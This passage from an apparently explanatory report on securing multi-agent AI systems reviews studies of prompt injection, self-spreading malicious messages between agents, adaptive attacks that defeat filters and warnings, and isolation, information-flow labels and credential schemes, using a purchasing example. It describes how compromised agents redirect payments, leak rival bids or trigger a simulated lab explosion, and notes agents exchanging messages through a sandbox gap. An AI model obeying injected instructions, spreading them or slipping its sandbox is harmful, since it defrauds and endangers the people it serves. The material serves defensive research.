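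Causes are also hard to identify when people, other agents and old memories can all affect an agent's behavior at once. Before the nine-day exchange, Shapira and colleagues had seen what looked like an endless loop between two agents, and the agents' principal panicked and took Flux offline. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going. People who run a platform can misread such an event as it happens, so outsiders should be careful about explaining the reported cases afterwards. Repeating an attack with and without the other agents, or with fresh and established memories, would give firmer answers about causes.

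Both platforms also allowed things that many companies would forbid. On Microsoft's, one person could register three official-sounding agents, and in *Agents of Chaos* every agent could rewrite its own instructions. A purchasing system could rule out both and might then fare much better. But its owner would have less information when something went wrong. Only someone who could trace messages across Microsoft's whole network could see the proxy attack, whereas a buyer and a supplier can each inspect only their own agents' records.

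## Do warnings and safety instructions make an agent immune?

On Microsoft's platform, some agents apparently became more cautious after reading warnings posted by other agents. A firm can try to produce the same caution before an attack by writing a warning or safety rule into the agent's instructions, or by putting an example of a well-handled attack into its memory. It can also label text from other agents so that the model is less likely to mistake it for an order from its principal. The model's developer can train it to ignore instructions that appear in the material it works on.

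Warnings, remembered examples and labels are all text, and nothing forces the model to give them more weight than the attacker's message. Training changes the model itself, but only makes the right response more likely. An "immune" agent is therefore one that rarely fails against the kinds of messages it has been tested with.

### Seven agents in a simulated laboratory

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested instructions and memories on seven agents that ran a simulated chemistry laboratory. A manager agent assigned work, a robot engineer operated the equipment, and the others had specialist roles. The agents could message each other and run code. The experiment used five OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, two versions of GPT-4o, and GPT-4o-mini.

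Once the agents had started a research task, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction to cause an explosion. They never sent it to the manager, whose messages carry authority, or to the engineer, who would probably have obeyed without spreading it. The attack succeeded if any agent ran code that started the dangerous reaction.

Peigné and colleagues compared unprotected agents with four protections, each of which they gave to all seven agents:

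- A passive instruction asked the agent to beware of suspicious messages.
- An active instruction also asked it to counteract their spread.
- A passive "vaccine" was a false memory in which the agent had received a malicious request and refused it.
- In an active vaccine, the agent remembered refusing and also warning its colleagues.

None of these mentioned explosions. One false memory, for example, was about a request to send the laboratory's microscope to a particular address. The researchers ran 12 versions of the attack three times each on every model, for a total of 180 runs per protection.

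They measured cooperation separately. They took 30 agents from unprotected runs, each with a history of seven messages, added a protection and gave the agents six unusual but harmless instructions. GPT-4o judged whether each agent complied.

| Protection | Explosions in 180 runs | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 23 | 87.2% | 52.3% |
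| Active instruction | 22 | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 30 | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 18 | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The cooperation averages seem to include a sixth model that the paper doesn't list, but leaving it out would change them by only about a point.

Peigné and colleagues recommend the active vaccine for high-risk settings. It led to only four or five fewer explosions in 180 runs than the two instructions, a difference chance could easily produce. The better argument for it is that it didn't make the agents less cooperative. The "tax" in the paper's title, the loss of cooperation, thus comes mostly from the written instructions. One possible reason is that a general rule to be suspicious sets no limit on suspicion, while an example gives the model a case to compare with.

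The averages hide large differences between models. With either instruction, the later version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive instruction and 16.7% with the active one. The passive vaccine also prevented every explosion on that model, without reducing cooperation. The same vaccine had no effect on GPT-4o-mini, where half of the runs still ended in an explosion. GPT-3.5 Turbo caused 10 and 12 explosions in 36 runs with the instructions, compared with 5 without them. Those numbers are small, but they suggest that an extra warning may do harm.

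How often an agent accepts odd requests is a rough measure of cooperation, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't measure how much research the laboratory completed, and an agent that questions an odd request may be doing its job well. But suppliers often make odd but legitimate requests, such as splitting an invoice or delivering to a different gate, and companies would soon stop using a purchasing agent that refused five out of six of them.

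The protections also reduced the attack's spread. Agents sent fewer messages that furthered it, and the largest drop was 2.8 messages, for GPT-4 Turbo with the passive instruction. In one run with active vaccines, the first agent was compromised and tried to recruit others, but they refused and alerted the rest. A protection can therefore fail in one agent and still protect the group, at least against attacks as simple as these.

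### A warning against messages that spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a short, more specific warning. They added a paragraph to the agent's configuration file stating that some agents carry goals that spread themselves, and that a request to do something and pass the request on is a sign of such a goal. They used their first version of the warning without refining it, and it completely stopped their four action messages from spreading. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the compromised agent to remove the attacker's message from its own configuration file.

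They then tried to develop messages that would get around the warning, using the same method of repeated rewriting. The model that rewrote the messages could read the failed conversations. After 15 generations and more than 150 messages, none had spread beyond the first recipient. The most successful message, in which the request to be passed on was less obvious, compromised that recipient about 5% of the time.

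This is good evidence that the warning works against the messages they tried, but the evidence is limited. The researchers ran the adaptive test only on Claude Haiku 4.5, in the chain experiment, and don't report trying the warning on the coding team or against the ideologies. Even if the 150 messages had been independent attempts, zero successes would be consistent with up to about 2% of such messages spreading. Occasionally, a warned agent also carried out the requested action and refused only to pass the message on. That stops the spread but doesn't prevent harm from the action itself, such as deleting someone's files.

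The rewriting model also tended to produce messages containing explicit requests to spread them, which is what the warning describes. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that less explicit messages died out because agents stopped passing them on. They accept that a more sophisticated message might evade the warning, but expect that small changes to the warning would stop such a message. This prediction assumes that the defender finds out about the new message in time.

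Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted a similar search without any warning, even with a blank configuration file. Its training seems to have had the same effect as the warning has on Haiku.

Papadopoulos and colleagues don't report how much the warning reduced cooperation. Read literally, it forbids many ordinary requests to do something and pass it on, such as "Change the delivery date and tell the payments agent." A vaguer instruction greatly reduced cooperation in Peigné and colleagues' work, so a firm would need to measure this effect before relying on the warning.

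### Labels on messages from other agents

In 2024, Lee and Tiwari tested labels on OpenAI models as a defense against their self-copying text. Their method, LLM Tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiving agent can distinguish it from the user's words. On its own, this reduced the attack's success by only 5%, because an agent in a chain is supposed to act on what the previous agent sends, and it can't tell from a name whether the sender has been compromised.

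Combinations worked much better:

| Second protection | Attack success when combined with tagging |
|---|---|
| A special symbol that marks agents' text | 0% |
| An instruction never to modify the user's instructions | 3% |
| The user's instructions repeated around the other agent's text | 16% |

The 0% attack success rate against the combination may not last. The special symbol alone also stopped every attack at first, but success rose to 76% after Lee and Tiwari adapted the attack to it. They wrote all their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

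### Why a false invoice gets past a warning

These results are much better than those from Wang and Mannby's tests with forged records, where even strong models nearly always accepted a forged notice with no visible flaws. The difference is probably due to what the sender has to request in the message.

For a self-spreading message to work, the agent that receives it has to save it, repeat it to others and usually neglect its own work. This behaviour is strange, and a warning can describe it in a sentence. The laboratory attack was similarly conspicuous, because it required agents to drop their project for an emergency that nobody else had mentioned.

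Suppliers do change bank accounts, and a false notice of a change may match a true one word for word. Warning the purchasing agent about false notices gives it no way to tell them apart. It can accept both or refuse both, and refusing both means the loss of cooperation that Peigné and colleagues measured. The payments agent has the same problem when a colleague sends a routine request to pay. Warnings are thus best suited to stopping an agent from passing on a compromise. They help much less with false beliefs, or with requests that an agent would refuse only if it knew where they came from.

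*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Google DeepMind, introduces 100 test scenarios in which the injected text asks for a harmless action unrelated to the user's task. In one, an agent books a tutoring session and the attacker wants it to record someone's vital signs. Most earlier tests used harmful goals, so a model could pass by recognising the harm even if it had accepted the attacker's instruction as genuine. With a harmless goal, the model passes only if it treats text returned by a tool differently from its user's instructions.

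Obeying such a request matters even though the action is harmless. Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker can combine steps that each look routine into a harmful result.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers have made progress in training models against known attacks. Kurakin and colleagues report that fixed, pre-written injections had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time on attacks people wrote for a public competition.

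Attackers succeed more often when they can study a defence. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) got past twelve defences, in some cases raising the success rate from nearly 0% to over 90%. In their own experiments, they had a group of cooperating AI agents search for injections against four versions of Gemini and several open-weight models. The strongest attackers succeeded even against the most robust models, and every model's resistance fell considerably as the attacker became more capable. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash had remarkably low resistance, although they did well on ordinary capability tests.

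The set-up favoured the attacker because the researchers switched off the protections that Google places around Gemini and gave the attacking agents a score after every attempt. Someone who has compromised a supplier's sales agent gets much less feedback from the purchasing agent, although they could practise on their own copy if the purchasing agent runs on an open-weight model. The injections also arrived in tool results rather than in messages from another agent.

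In the same report, by contrast, the publicly available adaptive attacker Siren rarely succeeded, even against older models. Because adaptive attackers differ so much, a firm told that an agent was "tested against an adaptive attacker" should ask how capable that attacker was.

Filters that screen text before the model reads it have the same weakness. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with attacks that a language model had adapted to them. The PIGuard filter blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Some defences that limit what the whole system can do, whatever the model decides, still offered protection.

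*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one of these, Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy outside the model. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it did no better. However, the adapted attack was a single handwritten template, a much weaker test than Kurakin and colleagues' search.

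Protection outside the model reduced the share of tasks completed from 47.5% to 20.8% in a workplace chat application and from 56.3% to 28.5% in an office application. No attack had succeeded in the office application even without the defence, so the defence roughly halved task completion there with no measured gain in security. The defended runs also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

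### Protecting only some of the agents

A firm can warn its own agents but not its suppliers'. Peigné and colleagues protected all seven of their agents, so their results don't show how much it helps to protect only some. Part of the benefit can be estimated from the earlier model of spread, where guarding half of the agents halves the reproduction number from 3 to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows, but more slowly.

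The warned agents that repaired their compromised partners could improve on this. Suppose a compromised agent contacts its five peers one after another, and each guarded peer repairs it half of the time, after which it spreads nothing further. With a share *g* of agents guarded and the same 0.6 chance of compromising a vulnerable one, each contact leaves the sender compromised with probability *s* = 1 − 0.5*g*, and the reproduction number becomes:

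R = 0.6(1 − *g*)(1 + *s* + *s*² + *s*³ + *s*⁴)

For *g* = 0.5, R is about 0.92, just low enough for the outbreak to die out. Without repair, two-thirds of the agents would have to be guarded to stop it. The repair rate is invented, since Papadopoulos and colleagues give no figure. Few firms would want a supplier's agent to edit their agent's configuration file. A less intrusive version would have the guarded agent alert the supplier's staff instead.

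Guarded agents don't protect vulnerable ones that the attacker can reach directly. The guarded agents also keep receiving false reports from those vulnerable agents, and the warning does little to stop this.

### Small failure rates over thousands of messages

Even a low failure rate per message can be inadequate for an agent that handles thousands of messages. If each attack message succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.1% and *n* is 1,000, this is about 63%.

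| Failure rate per message | 100 messages | 1,000 messages | 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Only attack messages add to the risk, so a thousand quotes from an honest supplier don't increase it. But a compromised sales agent can send attack messages with little effort and may have months to do it.

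Real attempts aren't independent either. If an attacker keeps sending the same model a text that failed the first time, later copies will mostly fail too, so the true risk is lower than in the table. The risk is higher than in the table if the attacker learns from each refusal. An average success rate of 0.1% could also mean that one message in a thousand works nearly every time, and an attacker could reuse that message against every agent on the same model.

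Keeping the chance of any failure below 1% over 10,000 independent attack messages would require a failure rate of about one in a million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million trials with no failures, while Peigné and colleagues ran 180 trials for each protection.

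## What can isolation prevent?

Testing can't rule out rare failures, so a firm can assume that a supplier's compromised agent will eventually manipulate the firm's purchasing agent, and can limit what the purchasing agent could then do. These limits are called isolation. Ordinary software enforces them from outside the model, so they hold even when the manipulation fully succeeds.

Isolation also suits dealings between companies, because a firm can restrict its own agent however badly the supplier protects the other one.

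### Limits around the agent

A sandbox, such as a container, is a closed-off part of a computer in which an agent runs. The operating system controls which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. A compromised agent can still leak data inside the sandbox, such as rival suppliers' bids, because it needs a way to write to suppliers. The sandbox may also have unnoticed gaps, as when OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages in July 2026.

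Least privilege means giving an agent only the data, tools and rights that its current task needs. For example, the purchasing agent's permission to request payments could cover only one supplier, one order and one day. This limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but the agent can still misuse the rights it has.

Network segmentation applies the same idea to connections by limiting which agents can exchange messages. A firm could separate the agents that deal with outsiders from those that handle money, leaving one guarded connection between them. Yang and colleagues point out that the impact of an attack depends on what the agents it reaches are authorised to do, as well as on how many there are. Segmentation also helps when nobody is attacking. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found that changing the shape of a network changed which unauthorised agents received sensitive data,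 even though no agent was compromised.

Some designs put a checkpoint on every connection. *Scaling Multi-agent Systems* (Fleming, De Saint Marc et al., 2026) describes Cisco software that intercepts every message between agents and may rewrite it before delivery. The software improved accuracy by more than 10% on two question-answering tests, but that is little evidence about security. A checkpoint that rewrites messages could also remove signs of where a request came from, and an attacker who took over the checkpoint would control all the traffic.

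Separate memory for each counterparty keeps one supplier's text out of the firm's dealings with another. If the purchasing agent loads only supplier A's file when it writes to A, a message from A can't make the agent reveal B's bid from memory, and a planted note in A's file can't affect an order from B. But the agent also can't compare the two bids in either conversation, so another component has to do that.

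Limits on message rates slow an attack and give staff time to notice it, though the attacker may want only a single payment. A limit on forwarding could stop contagion altogether. Suppose each compromised agent compromises three others on average, and the software blocks any content that has already crossed two handoffs. One compromised agent then leads to 3 + 9 = 12 more on average, and the outbreak ends there. But the limit fails if an agent puts the attacker's request in its own words and the software treats the result as a new message, because the count then restarts at zero.

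### Separating reading from acting

The limits described so far apply whether or not an agent has met an attacker. A more precise approach restricts an agent according to what it has read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

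| Design | How it works | What the attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, but the agent can't respond to them either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
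| Map-reduce | A separate restricted model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | A planner with tools refers to outside text only by name, and a reader without tools processes it | Falsify what the reader extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program, which calls tools and readers | Falsify the data that the program handles |
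| Context minimisation | The software deletes a user's request after the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Influence that one step |

A firm could combine several of these for its purchasing agent:

1. An employee asks for 200 valves for at most $10,000. The planner, which has seen only this request, writes a program that asks the supplier for a quote, extracts four details, compares the price with the limit and, if the price is low enough, requests payment.
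2. The sales agent replies with a page of text. The software stores the page under a name, and the planner never sees what it contains.
3. The reader, a model without tools, picks out the item, price, delivery date and bank account.
4. Ordinary software checks the format. The item must be a code from the firm's catalogue, the price and date must be valid, and the account number must have ten digits.
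5. The program compares the price with the limit and either requests payment or stops.

Suppose the sales agent includes in its reply an instruction to send it the rival bids. The reader sees the instruction but has neither the bids nor any tools, and the planner, which has tools, never sees the instruction. The reader may still obey it and put nonsense in the fields, but the fields are too small to hold the instruction. If the catalogue has 1,000 items and the date falls within a year, the four fields carry about 72 bits, the equivalent of nine characters of text.

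Restricting the length of a field limits hidden instructions much more effectively than it limits harm. Nine characters are too few to manipulate a model, but a compromised agent can redirect a payment by supplying a different ten-digit bank account number.

### Labels that follow the data

In a longer task, the software has to keep track of where the attacker's text has gone. Information-flow control does this by attaching a label to every piece of data. For trust, there are two rules:

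- An output inherits the lowest trust level among its inputs.
- An action runs only if that level meets the action's requirement.

If trusted data has level 1 and untrusted data level 0, then an output *y* made from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ has the level

trust(*y*) = min(trust(*x*₁), …, trust(*x*ₙ))

and an action with requirement *r* runs only if this is at least *r*. A summary of forty internal documents and one supplier's email is therefore untrusted, even if the email added nothing to it. This is crude, but according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), tracking labels through a language model is still an open problem, so the output has to carry the labels of everything the model read.

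Some systems also apply the rule to decisions. In *SPA* (2026), which protects agents that persist across requests, an action inherits low trust if untrusted data determines whether it runs. By that standard, even the payment for the valves is untrusted, because it depends on the supplier's price.

Labels can also protect secrets. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that list who may read a piece of data. An output's label lists only the readers that all its inputs share. If the firm and supplier A may read A's bid, and the firm and supplier B may read B's, then only the firm may read a comparison of the two bids. The purchasing agent can't tell A to beat $9,400 if that figure came from B. This prevents a leak, but it also rules out a common bargaining tactic unless the firm makes an exception.

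Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built these rules into a system called FIDES. When a tool returns data that would lower the planner's trust level, FIDES hides the data behind a variable name so the planner can keep using its tools. If the planner needs information from the hidden text, it can get it from a reader in a restricted format. A yes-or-no answer is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit, so a firm may decide to let some actions depend on it.

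Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with planted attacks. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without its policy checks, and 0 times with the checks on. The zero depends on what counts as an attack, because AgentDojo had recorded three successes with the checks on. Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and excluded some, including attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking secrets. An attack that changed only a bank account number might be excluded this way.

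The protection was expensive. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

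In 2025 tests by Costa and colleagues, FIDES lost 34 points compared with the unprotected agent. The 8-point advantage they highlight is over an agent with the same policy checks. That advantage doubled to 16 points with the stronger model o1, so a current model would probably lose less compared with the unprotected agent.

The secrecy guarantee covers only direct data flows, so an attacker who can watch the agent's actions may still infer secrets from them. For example, supplier A can guess that it has the lowest bid if the purchasing agent stops bargaining.

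### When one protected agent instructs another

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, a planner first writes a Python program from the user's request. A special interpreter then runs the program, and a reader without tools processes outside data. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and can check a security policy before every tool call. CaMeL guarantees that outside data can't add an action that the program doesn't contain, though the data may influence which branch runs. Its developers call this guarantee control-flow integrity.

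In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that this guarantee can fail when CaMeL agents work together. In their example, an orchestrator got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained an instruction to email the details to an outsider. This instruction didn't affect the orchestrator or the database agent, because their planners never saw it. But the orchestrator's program put the summary, which included the instruction, into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the details to the outsider.

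Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They prove that if an orchestrator can pass on what its sub-agents report, as almost any useful one can, a single tool that returns untrusted data is enough to break the guarantee for the whole system. The payments agent in the purchasing example has this weakness if it accepts requests as free text.

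Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data and its labels, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. They tested multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator divides work among specialised agents, with 949 attacks for each model and set-up. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

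| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% comes from about nine boundary laundering attacks, out of 4,745 attacks in total. An attacker who deliberately targeted this weakness would probably succeed more often against separately protected agents. The newest models resisted nearly all the attacks without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers might do better.

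*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger loss on a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by another 0.85 for the strongest two.

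Most failures occurred because a program written in advance couldn't respond to unexpected results. In some runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period, so it returned data for a similar one, and the program continued anyway. A supplier could exploit this weakness by quoting for a cheaper valve, unless the program compares the item code with the order.

The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which every agent takes orders from a single parent and starts each job without a history, so it excludes agents that talk as equals, share memory or remember earlier conversations. The interpreter can also miss some indirect dependencies, which weakens the guarantee in practice. A buyer can treat a sales agent's reply as untrusted data without the supplier's cooperation, but only the supplier can make the sales agent treat the buyer's messages the same way.

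*SafeFlow* (2026) also tracks information across agents, but relies on a language model for some of the labelling. The same case can therefore lead to different decisions, and an attacker might be able to trick the model into assigning the wrong labels.

Strict labels cause another problem in larger systems. As agents exchange data, more of them handle something restricted, and the software blocks more of their work. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this "label creep" in networks of 5 to 20 agents, without language models. Each simulated agent kept the strictest label it had encountered, and the researchers counted the tool calls that introduced a restrictive label or ran under one.

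Networks with more direct connections had less label creep (rank correlation of up to −0.96), because data in a sparse network passes through intermediaries and restricts them too. With five agents and four sensitive tool calls out of 20, sending everything through an orchestrator restricted about 5 percentage points more of the calls than connecting all the agents directly. This conflicts with the advice to limit connections so that compromises spread less. Connecting every pair also makes the network harder to monitor, since 5 agents need 10 connections and 20 agents need 190.

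Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced label creep without extra connections. But no arrangement eliminated it, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a controlled way to relax labels. A purchasing firm could probably also reduce label creep by starting each order with a fresh memory, so that a restrictive label from one supplier wouldn't carry over to the next order.

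### A false account number in the right format

None of these designs verifies that a bank account belongs to the supplier. If the compromised sales agent gives the attacker's account number, the number passes the format check because it has ten digits, and it reaches the payment request as data. The attacker gets the money even though CaMeL's guarantee holds, since the attack adds no action.

The label does show that the account number came from outside, and a rule that payments need a trusted account number would block the fraud. But it would also block every other payment, because honest suppliers' account numbers come from outside too. The firm needs a trusted source for the number. The payments agent could look up the supplier named in the approved order in a register of accounts that the firm has already vetted, and ignore the number in the sales agent's reply.

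With the register in place, the fraud fails even if the purchasing agent accepts the false number. This protection disappears if another agent updates the register from suppliers' emails, so changes of account need a separate check. The register protects only one of the four fields, so the sales agent can still quote just under the limit for goods worth much less, or promise a delivery date that the supplier can't meet. The program will then take the branch that leads to a purchase, as the attacker intended.

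*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this gap can be. In the attacks it describes, the agent kept to its user's task but mistook the attacker's text for trusted details, such as a message sender's name. Against leading defences, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while false details succeeded up to 50% of the time. Choi and colleagues recommend separating trusted data from untrusted data, as well as separating data from instructions. The purchasing firm could do this by taking the supplier's name from the account that sent the message and never from the message itself.

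### Four defences in one small system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested isolation together with other defences on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. The four defences were signed messages that record where they came from, screening of everything that enters or leaves an agent, tools limited by role, and detection of unusual communication. They tried each of 14 attack routes 50 times and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role.

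The table shows how often attacks succeeded with each defence alone and with all four. The last column is an average over the 14 routes, calculated from the other columns.

| Defence | Through user input (3 routes) | Through tool results (4) | Through agents' messages (4) | Through the orchestrator (3) | All 14 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
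| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Screening | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Detection of unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together lowered the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Their category figures imply 3.2%, so one of the numbers is probably wrong, but the reduction is large either way.

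Limiting tools by role, the purest form of isolation of the four defences, had the smallest effect on its own. It stopped every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool, so the attacks that still succeeded presumably misused permitted tools or corrupted the agents' reports. Screening had the largest effect, but it relies partly on a classifier that looks for instructions. Adaptive attackers have got past similar filters, and Paul and Nandy refined their attacks only against the written safety instructions, not against the four defences. Oddly, screening every message between agents did not change the success rate of attacks through those messages, which stayed at exactly 31%.

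The result for signed messages may not apply to a compromised agent. The attackers in this test controlled what agents read but not the agents themselves. An attacker who controls a sales agent can probably sign messages as that agent.

This was one small system doing one kind of work, on three models from 2024. Paul and Nandy don't report how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed, but they do report a 2.3% false positive rate for screening. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 29% of jobs with 15 messages would have at least one legitimate message flagged. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a job of 4.8 seconds, which few firms would notice.

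### Tasks that depend on free text

Isolation works best when a firm can decide in advance what it needs to learn from a supplier. This was often impossible in the banking tasks that Costa and colleagues used. In 44% of them, compared with 5% of the office tasks, the right actions depended on what the agent read. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked most of the resulting transactions, as its designers intended.

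Purchasing has similar cases. A supplier might write that the valve is no longer available, that the replacement needs a different seal, and that half the order could arrive early. A form with four fields can't hold all of this, and a program written before the reply arrived probably has no branch for it. The firm can add fields and branches for common cases, but the form would need a free-text field to cover every possible reply.

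A person could approve the exceptions, but Costa et al. and Beurer-Kellner et al. both warn that people who have to confirm too many actions start to approve unsafe ones. Beurer-Kellner et al. also doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for narrower tasks.

Another option is to let an agent read the supplier's text, but remove some of its permissions once it has. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system that restricts a sub-agent's tools after the sub-agent has read untrusted data. The purchasing agent could then discuss the replacement valve with the sales agent but not order it. An employee would have to approve the new item and price before another agent placed the order.

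## Can an agent verify whom it is dealing with?

Separate memories for each supplier and a register of vetted bank accounts work only if the purchasing firm knows which supplier sent a message. Otherwise an impostor could write in supplier A's name and receive whatever the firm would tell A.

Knowing the sender is only one part of trusting an agent. In *Agentic Communication Networks*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ask which agent is acting, on whose behalf and under what authority. A buyer may also want to know what software the agent is running and how it has behaved. There is a separate mechanism for checking each of these.

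| Question | Mechanism | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | Signed identity | A stranger using the supplier's name | Who is steering the agent now |
| For whom does it act, and what may it do? | Delegation credential | An agent without a mandate, or beyond it | Misuse of a valid mandate |
| What software is it running? | Attestation | A swapped or altered program | What the program has read since it started |
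| How has it behaved? | Reputation | A known cheat under the same name | A change since the last order |

### One order, checked step by step

Most of these mechanisms rely on digital signatures. The sales agent uses its private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail.

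Suppose the purchasing agent wants a quote for 200 valves:

1. The purchasing firm already has the sales agent's public key, perhaps from the supply contract. It sends a random number, and the sales agent signs and returns it. This rules out a stranger without the key, as well as a recording of an earlier session.
2. The sales agent presents a credential in which the supplier's sales director authorises it to sell goods for up to $20,000 until the end of the month. Ordinary software checks the director's signature, the limit and the date. This rules out the supplier's recruitment agent, which has a genuine identity but no business selling valves.
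3. The sales agent signs its quote, including the order number and the time. This rules out changes on the way and the reuse of last month's quote.

If an attacker compromises the sales agent through a document it reads, the agent still has its key and its mandate. It therefore signs the random number correctly, presents a valid credential and signs a quote that contains the attacker's bank account. All three checks correctly pass, because the supplier's authorised agent did send the message. After the money has gone, the signature may help the buyer in a dispute over who bears the loss.

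Storing the key more securely helps against theft. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes keeping keys in a secure module that returns only signed results, so the model never has the key and can't leak it in its text. An attacker then can't copy the key and impersonate the agent from another computer. But an attacker who controls the agent can still use the key until the supplier cleans the agent, because the module signs whatever the agent submits.

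The checks are still useful against cruder attacks. For example, the fake auditors on Microsoft's platform could not have produced a mandate signed by the platform's owner.

### Permissions that can only shrink

An agent often needs to pass on part of its authority to another agent. The simplest way is to hand over its own access token, but then the second agent can do everything the first one can. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password, doesn't solve this well. According to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), it wasn't designed to efficiently handle agents that delegate to further agents. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that firms using it unmodified end up either letting the agent reuse its user's token or issuing broad, fixed keys. Both make it hard to establish afterwards who did what.

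*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three linked tokens. One identifies the user and another the agent. The user signs the third, which lists what the agent may do and when the permission ends.

Longer chains need a rule that keeps authority from growing along the way. In *AgentCap* (2026), an agent can derive a new permission from its own only if

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*

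where *a* is the permitted action, *r* the resource it applies to, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of times an agent may still pass the permission on. The marked letters belong to the new permission. If the purchasing agent may request payment for order 417 up to three times before 17:00, with *d* = 2, it can let a sub-agent do so once before 16:00, with *d* = 1. No agent further down the chain can turn this into permission to change a supplier's bank details, because the action has to stay the same.

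The rule limits the number of calls but not the amount of money, so a single call could pay $100 or $100,000 unless *r* also fixes the amount. It also compares each new permission only with its parent, so an agent with three calls could give three to each of five sub-agents, making 15 in total, unless the software counts them all against the same budget. *AgentCap*'s gateway already checks the remaining budget before each call, so it is the natural place to do this counting.

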